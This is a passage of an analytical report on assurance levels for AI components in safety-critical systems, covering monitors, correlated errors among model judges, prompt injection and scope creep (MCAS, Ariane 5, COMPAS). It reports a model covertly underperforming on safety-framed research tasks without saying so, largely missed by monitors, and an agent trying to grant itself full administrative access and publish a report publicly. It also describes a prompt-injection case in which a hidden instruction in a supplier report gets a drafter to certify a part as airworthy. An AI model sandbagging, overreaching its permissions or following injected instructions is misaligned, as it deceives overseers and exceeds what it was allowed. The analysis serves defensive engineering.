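The disadvantage is that an elevator controller with a thoroughly tested back-up would be in the same class as one with none, and designers would have less reason to build the back-up. Srivastava partly avoids this by letting controls affect the work in other ways. For example, a system that could cause severe harm goes into the strictest of four monitoring tiers if its controls are weak. With verified controls, current evidence and fast detection of harm, it can move to the second-strictest tier but no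 lower. The practical difference from an ordinary level reduction is therefore smaller than it first appears.

The method is also stricter about what counts as a working control. It has four stages of evidence:

- **Present:** the control exists.
- **Designed:** reviewers have confirmed that it works outside the model's own judgement, that the model can't get around it and that it fails safely.
- **Observed:** tests show that it meets a target set in advance.
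- **Verified:** an independent party has confirmed the test results.

In a high-consequence system, a control must reach at least the third stage before anyone may rely on it, and Srivastava expects the fourth. Nobody has tested whether the method leads to better decisions, and Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to check. Still, requiring measured evidence would improve any of the schemes that lower a level because of a safeguard.

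It would be especially useful for human checks, which the older standards often credit on little evidence. Srivastava would credit a reviewer only if the reviewer can block or reverse the action and has been tested with planted errors under a realistic workload. To show with 95% confidence that its engineers miss fewer than one omission in 100, an airline would have to plant 299 omissions in draft maintenance notes during normal shifts, and the engineers would have to catch every one.

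## Does isolation hold when the component is a learned model?

Engineers can lower a component's level when the rest of the design contains its failures. For a learned model, that depends on four assumptions:

- A simple monitor can recognise a bad output.
- The model and whatever checks it rarely fail together.
- The data the model reads cannot act as commands.
- The model fails in the same ways whatever its job is called.

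Engineers already examine the first two for ordinary software. In conventional avionics they can mostly take the last two for granted, because a program reads numbers in fixed formats and receives no description of its own job.

### Can a simple monitor recognise a bad output?

Isolation can hold if engineers can state in advance what a bad output looks like. For an aircraft, one example is an output that would take it outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson et al., 2023) finds compelling evidence that run-time assurance, which uses monitors to catch such outputs, works well in aviation.

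Proof checkers are also reliable. A proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows the rules of logic, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI found the proof, or how. The checker can't verify that the theorem is the one people meant to prove, so someone still has to read the theorem's statement.

A schema guarantees less, because it only lists the fields a record must have and the values each field may take. A schema for the airline's maintenance notes could require a part number and a defect code from an approved list. It would reject a note with no part number, but accept one that gave the wrong part number or failed to mention a crack.

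For many jobs people give to language models, checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. A simple rule can reject a drug dose above the maximum, but noticing a misdiagnosis takes the patient's history and roughly a doctor's knowledge. Open-ended code is also hard to check, because tests only show that a program works on the inputs someone chose, and no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave as intended. Most of Knight and Leveson's programs failed after passing every acceptance test.

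Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, gives a general reason for the difficulty. If a conventional program could work out the right answer for every input, engineers would use that program instead of the AI.

Adelard also describes two situations in which nobody needs to know the right answer. In the first, every possible output is safe. For instance, an AI could adjust a plant's settings within a fixed range in which engineers had shown every combination to be safe. That makes a monitor unnecessary, but it isn't a reason to use the AI, since a random number generator would be just as safe. In the second, the AI proposes many designs, and conventional tools evaluate each one before anyone uses it. The AI can then fail most of the time, because only one design has to pass.

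Fenn and colleagues review the standard and some newer ways to contain a complex component, and ask what would happen if that component were a neural network.

| Arrangement | How it contains failures | Difficulty with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Active monitor | A monitor blocks invalid outputs | The monitor has to know where the model performs badly |
| Back-up | The component reports its own failure and a back-up takes over | There is little evidence that models can detect their own errors |
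| Run-time assurance | Monitors watch inputs and outputs, and switch to a trusted function | The monitors have to catch every failure |
| Value overriding | A worst-case value replaces an uncertain estimate | The model can be wrong and confident |
| Function modification | A later step corrects the output by a proven margin | The step can't correct for something the model never detected |
| Input partitioning | A conventional program handles the inputs the model finds difficult | The model gets no level reduction |

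Function modification can give a guarantee that covers only part of the problem. An object detector draws a box around each obstacle it finds, and the box may be slightly too small. Researchers in the car industry proved how much to enlarge the boxes so that each would contain its whole obstacle, given the accuracy measured in training. The guarantee doesn't cover obstacles that the detector misses, because they have no box to enlarge.

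Input partitioning suits a collision-avoidance system for drones because a large lookup table already contains the correct advice. Neural networks replace most of the table to save memory and power, while the table still handles the inputs on which the networks perform poorly. The designers used formal verification to show where the networks and the table agree. However, few tasks have a table of correct answers. The networks and the table also each work alone on their share of the inputs, so both need the full assurance level.

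Run-time assurance is the most promising arrangement for a level reduction. If the monitors, the switch and the trusted function are all at level A, current practice would let the model be at level C on three conditions:

1. The model itself reaches at least level C, and nobody has already claimed a reduction at a higher level of the design.
2. The monitors correctly detect all of the model's failure conditions, in all operating conditions.
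3. No failure of the model can cause the monitors to fail.

Partitioning could satisfy the third condition. Fenn and colleagues were unsure whether learned models could satisfy the other two. Researchers have since shown that level C is feasible for selected applications, which leaves detection as the main obstacle.

Detection is especially hard when the component's job is to perceive the world. A monitor for a self-driving car has to locate the other vehicles, which usually requires AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept this and propose layers of protection. The first guard might use some AI, with simpler guards around it and conventionally engineered ones in the outermost layer. That reduces how much anyone has to trust the AI, but the outer guards can only act on what they can measure.

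A monitor could instead look for unfamiliar inputs and switch the model off when it finds one. The National Academies warn that these detectors make mistakes too, because a network learns only the features its training task requires. For example, a sign reader that tells signs apart only by their letters might treat a new kind of sign in an unusual colour as familiar. Relying on the model's confidence value has a similar weakness. Adelard says engineers should not treat this value as a probability or use it in reliability calculations.

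A separate sensor would help with known problems. For example, the monitor could use a light meter to detect when it is too dark for the camera. If the monitor used the same sensors as the main system, a single bad input could cause errors in both. Critics of separate sensors argue that the monitor should still share the main system's sensors because they will always be better.

### Do learned models fail independently?

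When no simple rule can check a language model's output, developers often have a second model check it. This helps only if the second model tends to be right when the first is wrong.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used records from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models answering 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted only the questions both got wrong, so that shared correct answers would not make the models seem alike. Among the 71 models, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among the 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13%.

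Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and unrelated people would probably agree on them too. But the researchers also found that models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards, and that more accurate models shared more errors even across companies. When they used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

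Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judging more directly. Nine models graded written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The researchers compared the grades with a measure of how similar each judge was to the model it graded. The measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

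In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions if they were independent, so they would score 0 if they agreed on 82% and 0.5 if they agreed on 91%. The full version also counts which wrong answers the models favour.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers correct for its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

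Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to work out what shared errors cost. If two models judge the same false claim, the chance that both accept it is:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent. If both models have the same error rate p, the second model misses this share of the first one's errors:

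p + ρ(1 − p)

| Error rate of each model | Share missed if errors are independent | Share missed if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 37% |
| 1% | 1% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 30% |

As with the guidance program and its monitor, making both models more accurate hardly improves the check once shared errors dominate. At a correlation of 0.3, a second model of equal accuracy can reduce the error rate by at most a factor of about three. This assumes that the correlation stays the same as error rates fall, which may not be true.

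Choosing a checker from a different family of models is a common precaution, but it helps little if the less related checker makes more mistakes of its own. Gorbett and colleagues tested the precaution with 15 models on five datasets, using classifiers that judged claims by the models' internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

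Adding more models has a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they were worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same abilities would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements about language.

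Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. That is about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict, so measuring pairs can understate how often a whole group fails together. Some of the 17 problems may have faulty answer keys, though, which would make every model look wrong.

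AI-written programs also tend to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents wrote 69 programs, and the researchers ran the 48 that passed the acceptance tests on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The researchers traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

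Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Groups of three gained only 43% of the reliability that independent failures would have given them, and less than 30% when one model had written all three programs.

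A second model can therefore be a useful filter, but its agreement with the first is poor grounds for a lower level, because developers would have to show that the two models are independent. Two language models from competing companies were probably trained on much of the same text, and an airline that buys them usually can't find out how much. The airline could still measure how much their errors overlap by giving the checker a sample of the drafter's real mistakes and counting how many it caught. Giving the checker an easier task, such as confirming that each defect in the log appears in the note, would probably help too.

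Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. The test can't detect consistent mistakes, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

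### Can data act as commands?

Partitioning doesn't check the data that programs are allowed to exchange. In conventional avionics, bad data is usually a wrong number. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, and it can't reliably distinguish them.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model may follow them as though they came from its user. If the maintenance-note drafter reads a supplier's report that contains a hidden instruction to describe a part as airworthy, it might do so regardless of what else the report contains.

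Memory protection would not prevent this, because no program writes to an address outside its partition. The report arrives through a permitted channel, the drafter reads it as designed, and the false note leaves through another permitted channel. A program that takes an altitude as input can reject a number outside the possible range, but text has no such range. Databases had a similar problem with attackers who typed commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, but current language models have no equivalent separation.

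Developers can make attacks harder by training models to ignore injected instructions and adding filters to catch them. But attackers can keep rewording an instruction until one version works, so a low attack success rate in tests doesn't give a failure probability the way a record of broken parts does. A safer design limits what an injected instruction can achieve even if the model follows it.

CaMeL is a design of this kind, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work among two models and a piece of ordinary software:

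1. One model sees the user's request, but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program of the steps to take.
2. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as an address. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks each action against a set of rules.

Suppose an engineer asks the system to send an inspection report to the address in a meeting's minutes. An instruction hidden in the minutes can't add a step that deletes files, because only the first model writes the steps and it never receives the minutes. The instruction could still supply a false address, so the software has to apply a rule about whether the report may go to an address from that source.

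On a public set of tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77% with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL typically used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of running a model. Someone also has to write the rules, and users may approve actions without reading them if the software requests approval too often. CaMeL also can't stop injected text from corrupting a summary, so the false maintenance note could still get through. But it provides something close to avionics isolation for actions, because conventional software enforces the limits even when injected text has manipulated a model.

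Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an AI agent have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work without supervision, such as human approval of its actions. Developers can apply the rule by looking at a system's connections, without testing the model. The rule makes some agents less useful, since an assistant that reads strangers' emails, consults a private calendar and sends replies has all three properties and would need supervision. An agent with only two can still be unsafe. For example, one that reads public web pages and posts to a company's account could publish an attacker's message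 without any access to private data.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how much a component's connections can matter. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the exchange's internal AI tools. These helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026).

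If someone who takes control of an internal AI tool can get from there to the wallet engineers, the worst consequence is the loss of what the wallets hold. This is true even if the tool's ordinary mistakes only waste some staff time, which would seem to justify a low level. The theft was about 630 times the US military's threshold for a catastrophic loss. Testing the underlying model's abilities would not have revealed this worst consequence, because it depended on what the tool could reach inside Binance.

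The AI tool was not necessarily the main cause. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The attackers might well have found another route to the engineers. But anyone who classified the tool only by its intended job would have missed the route the attackers used.

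### Does it matter what the job is called?

A conventional program gives the same result whether its developers call it a toy or a safety system, so engineers can test it under one description and use it under another. A language model's prompt usually describes the job, so the description is one of the model's inputs.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report on its GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make AI models more able. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Its output did not mention that its work was worse. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed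 essentially no gap.

The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved activities such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The result therefore doesn't show that the model does worse at everything described as safety work.

For containment, it matters more that the component did not openly refuse than why its work got worse. Other parts of the system can usually detect and handle a refusal, because the component has stopped working. When a component instead does poor work without saying so, it produces wrong output, which Fenn and colleagues note is typically harder to detect than no output, and OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed this behaviour.

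A test under the wrong description could also give a misleading failure rate. Testing GPT-6 Astra only under the capabilities framing would have overestimated its completion rate under the safety framing by about 60%. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but did not find the exact cause, so developers can't easily predict which other descriptions might have a similar effect.

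This is awkward for anyone who uses a language model as a monitor, because the prompt will often describe the task as safety work. OpenAI studied research tasks, and a model might show no such gap when it checks maintenance notes. If there were a gap, two copies of the model with the same prompt would share it, creating another common cause of failure. Developers could check for a gap by running the same tests under several descriptions of the task, including the exact prompt they plan to use in service. They would have to repeat the tests for every new model, because GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed.

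## What happens when a component's job grows after it is classified?

A classification describes a component's job at the time engineers analysed it. If the job grows and nobody repeats the analysis, the component keeps a level that may now be too low. This is scope creep, and it can affect a component that nobody has edited. The airline's maintenance-note drafter could outgrow its classification in at least six ways:

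| What changes | Example | Does anyone edit the drafter? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The drafter starts filing routine notes itself | Perhaps one line of its prompt, or only a permission |
| Operating conditions | The airline buys a type of aircraft that nobody tested the drafter on | No |
| Reliance | Engineers stop comparing drafts with the original log entries | No |
| Connections | Another program starts ordering parts based on the notes | No |
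| The model | The supplier replaces the underlying model | Yes, but the airline may not notice |
| Number of copies | Fifty airlines use the drafter instead of one | No |

The drafter's level still applies when its model is replaced, because the drafter's mistakes have the same consequences as before. But the evidence behind that level is out of date, because it came from tests of the old model.

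Running more copies of the drafter multiplies the total risk, even though the risk per note stays the same. If the drafter omits a defect in one note in 10,000 and an airline writes 50 notes a day, an omission happens about every 200 days. Across fifty airlines of that size, one happens about every four days. Copies can also fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety analyses to cover how suppliers distribute updates, and they cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers around the world in 2024.

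### MCAS: more authority over the tail

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to change how heavy the control column felt to the pilot. The software moved the horizontal stabilizer, a large surface on the tail. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed the certification of MCAS in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing first designed the software for windup turns, in which a pilot steadily tightens a turn at high speed, and later modified it for low speeds, where the aircraft tended to pitch up when its wings met the air at a steep angle.

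Boeing gave the component more control over the stabilizer along with its new job. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes the investigators of the first crash, who found that Boeing had raised the limit on the stabilizer's movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, much more than the original safety assessment specified.

Boeing's hazard analysis rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The company reasoned that pilots could counter the movement with the trim controls or cut power to the stabilizer (Bellamy, 2019). The rating meant that Boeing did not have to analyse the failure more rigorously, according to Indonesian conclusions quoted by the aviation site AirInsight. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing did not test the full 2.5-degree movement at low speed in a flight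 simulator or look at repeated wrong activations. The joint review found that the hazard and safety assessments had not consistently kept up with changes to the function.

According to the joint review's figures, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees. Under the earlier limit of 0.6 degrees, the movement would have stopped by itself after about two seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond. Raising the limit to 2.5 degrees let the movement last more than nine seconds, so Boeing was now relying on a pilot's quick reaction instead of a limit in the software, yet the rating stayed the same.

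According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS also relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. In October 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air Flight 610 gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the trim controls to relieve the force on the column, but KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, found that the crew pulled back on the column without trimming consistently. The force on the column reached 103 pounds at one point. The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people.

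The larger MCAS needed new code and went through a formal certification process. FAA staff who worked on flight tests knew about the change, but Courthouse News reports that certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the US inspector general they had not known. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* adds that the FAA paid little attention to MCAS because Boeing had presented it as a modification of the older speed trim system.

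The FAA's rule for changed aircraft also had a gap. It covers the parts that change and the parts that a change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule did not cover them, even though a fault in one could now cause MCAS to move the stabilizer. The joint review recommended that the rule also cover "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensors.

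Scope creep was one of several causes. KNKT thought a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and relying on a single sensor would have been a weakness even with the original limit. But the larger movement meant that a sensor fault could affect the aircraft much more, and a new hazard analysis would have been the natural way to catch that.

### Ariane 5: the same program on a faster rocket

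On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from the Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures how a rocket is moving and which way it points. An alignment function prepares the unit while the rocket stands still before launch, and its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let the function run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart it quickly instead of spending at least 45 minutes realigning the unit. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it "for commonality reasons".

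The failure then unfolded in five steps:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so a number inside the alignment function grew much larger than its designers had expected.
2. The program tried to store the number in a 16-bit format, which can hold nothing above 32,767. It had no protection against a larger number and produced an error.
3. The specification required the computer to shut down after any error of this kind. The back-up unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.
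4. The main computer mistook the unit's diagnostic data for flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, broke up and destroyed itself.

The alignment function would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they thought those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, and because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. Their reasoning held for Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

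Testing could also have caught the mistake. The engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. The board later reproduced the failure by running the software with the actual flight data.

Reclassifying the inertial unit would not have prevented the failure, because losing the unit would have been disastrous on either rocket and it would have received the same level again. However, the evidence that the unit worked was out of date. The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits, which engineers could have compared with the new trajectory.

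The alignment function is a harder case for role-based tiering. It had no job after lift-off, so an analyst who asked only what the rocket relied on it to do would have called it harmless. It was dangerous because it shared a computer with software the rocket needed. The board's first recommendation was to switch it off at lift-off and, more generally, to run no unneeded software in flight. AI agents often have a similar problem because people leave them with tools and permissions from earlier tasks.

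### COMPAS: from managing offenders to sentencing them

A component's authority can also grow when people start using its output for more serious decisions. COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012 and attached the scores to the reports judges read before sentencing.

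Those reports contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge in Eric Loomis's case still cited the score among the reasons for ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, and in 2016 the state's highest court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores, with limits. A score must not determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone is imprisoned, and it must not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision in the community. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had given independent reasons for it.

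It is usually hard to tell how much a score affects a decision, but one judge gave an estimate. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Tim Brennan, who created COMPAS with a colleague, then testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence by six months, to 18 months, and said that was probably what Zilly would have received without the score.

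Brennan also testified that he had wanted to stay away from the courts but "gradually softened" as he realised how many decisions judges make. Much scope creep probably happens this way. Each new use seems like a small extension of the last, and nobody has to approve the total change.

A score that works for one decision can be misleading for another. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains other judges to use risk scores, told ProPublica that a man who had molested a child every day for a year might score as low-risk because he had a job, while a homeless drunk would score as high-risk. Boessenecker thought such factors were more useful for deciding what support someone needed on probation than for deciding whether to imprison them. Mistakes are also more serious in prison decisions, where they can take away months of someone's freedom, than in support decisions, where they might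 waste a place in a treatment programme.

On the US military's scale, COMPAS would be "influential" software in both jobs, because a person always makes the decision. Only the severity of a mistake increased, so a review of only the program's formal authority would have found no change.

### How human checking fades

If a component gets a low level because a human checks it, that level is right only while people keep checking carefully. Aviation has had trouble with this assumption too. FAA test guidance often allows a pilot one second to notice a malfunction and three seconds to react, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported these times. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. As autopilots became more reliable, pilots had less reason to watch them, but the figure stayed in the guidance. A NASA study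 found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

There is a more detailed record of the same change in AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median turn, or stretch of work between one stop and the next, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

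Users also changed how they supervised the agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. That is reasonable for programming, where people can undo most mistakes, but interrupting does not help after a harmful action has happened.

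The growth in long turns did not jump when Anthropic released new models. The company takes this as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The agent's role could therefore keep growing even if its abilities stayed the same. The evidence is limited because the data cover one company's customers, mostly programmers, and the number of users was growing quickly.

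*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later experiment that tested whether people notice a bad request. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of requests.

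The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that frequent approvals work badly, because it was introducing an automatic alternative. But neither fact easily explains the drop within a session, since the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

The automatic check, a model that reviews each action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People caught only six of the 116 it missed; they would have caught about 16 if the two checks had failed independently. Using both would have raised the total to 89.6%, so an analysis that counted the person as a strong second check would have been badly wrong.

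People review some things carefully. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come less often and contain more to disagree with. Designers who want a human check to count towards a lower level should probably ask reviewers for fewer, more important decisions.

### A new role without new code

Giving an avionics program a new job usually means writing new requirements, changing the code, testing it and releasing a new version. At each step, someone can ask whether the program's level is still right, but people can miss all of these chances, as they did with MCAS.

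A general-purpose agent removes most of them. It can already do many jobs, and often only its prompt or permissions keep it in its current one. Suppose a manager at the airline adds a sentence to the drafter's prompt telling it to file routine notes without waiting for an engineer. If the drafter already has permission to write to the maintenance record, it now decides which notes nobody needs to check. As with the greenhouse controller's rewritten prompt, there is no code change to trigger a review.

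Anthropic found that by June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run programs such as Python without asking. In practice, these narrow-looking rules permit almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. Another 5% of users had allowed every command. The share of users who wrote their own rules for running commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

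An agent can also try to expand its own role. Anthropic describes a case in which staff asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automatic check stopped both actions. Nobody had decided to give the agent a bigger job, but the convenient method it chose for a small one required much more authority.

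Suppliers can also change a component's role. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several plans, replacing human approval for users who had not chosen a setting. According to the company's evidence, this made most of those users safer. But if a customer had classified the agent assuming that a person approved each action, the new default made that classification out of date.

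As agents spread, the number of copies grows too. According to another Anthropic study, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

### What triggers a new classification?

Existing rules catch different kinds of growth, depending on what makes someone look again.

Under NASA's software requirements, when software moves to a different class or becomes safety-critical, the project manager must update the plan and any affected contracts to meet the new requirements. This would cover an engineer's plotting tool that mission controllers started using to decide when to fire a spacecraft's thrusters. But the rule only covers what to do after the class has changed, so someone still has to notice that the controllers are using the tool.

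DO-178C's section on previously developed software applies when developers modify a program, install it on another aircraft, or move it to a new processor or compiler. For a new aircraft, engineers repeat the safety assessment and set the level again. If the old evidence falls short of the new level, developers have to fill the gaps. This is a strong rule against casual reuse, but it requires no extra software work if the level and the certification basis stay the same. A unit like Ariane's, which was equally critical on both rockets, could meet both conditions, so engineers would have to catch any problem caused by the new trajectory when they tested the whole system.

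Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that gives an AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the legal duties of the system's provider. An airline that bought a general-purpose assistant for writing emails would face those duties if it began using the assistant to choose between job applicants, even if nobody changed the software. The same duties apply to anyone who substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk, for instance by making an unplanned change that affects whether it meets the Act's requirements.

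The original supplier normally has to give the new provider the information it needs, unless the supplier has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers have an obvious reason to include such a statement, and doing so could leave the airline responsible for a model it can't examine.

Article 25 is weaker when a system's purpose stays the same. If recruiters had always used a high-risk system to rank applicants but gradually stopped reading the lower-ranked applications, the system would gain much more influence without any change to its stated purpose.

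The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a rule for models that change. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how it will assess the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might retrain a program that flags urgent X-rays and release the new version only if it misses no more urgent cases than the old one. The plan would not let the program start diagnosing patients by itself, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

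According to Adelard, developers of systems that keep learning in service would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe, which it considers infeasible in most cases. A list of permitted changes, each with its own test, is much easier to assess. Companies that rent a model from a supplier could do the same, but only if the supplier tells them before changing the model or lets them keep the old version.

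| Rule | Growth it catches | Growth it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FAA rule for changed aircraft | New functions and the parts they affect | New importance of an unchanged part |
| NASA software classes | A move into a higher class or a safety-critical job | Growth that nobody reports or that stays within a class |
| DO-178C | Modified code, a new aircraft or a new processor | New operating conditions at the same level |
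| EU AI Act, Article 25 | A new high-risk purpose, even with the same software | More reliance or more copies for the same purpose |
| FDA change plans | A changed model in the same role | More reliance on the device, or more copies |

All five rules depend on an event, such as a modification or a new purpose, but reliance on a component usually grows without one. Engineers might gradually stop reading the original log entries, for example, so catching this kind of growth takes regular measurement.

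### Can software enforce a classification?

An organisation can make some kinds of growth impossible without a review. It could record a component's classification as a list of the model version, the permissions, the data sources and the systems that receive its output. Ordinary software would compare this list with the actual settings each time the component started, and block anything not on the list. The manager who wanted the drafter to file its own notes would then need a new permission that only the people responsible for the classification could grant. A similar comparison for MCAS would have shown 2.5 degrees in the software and 0.6 in the original safety assessment.

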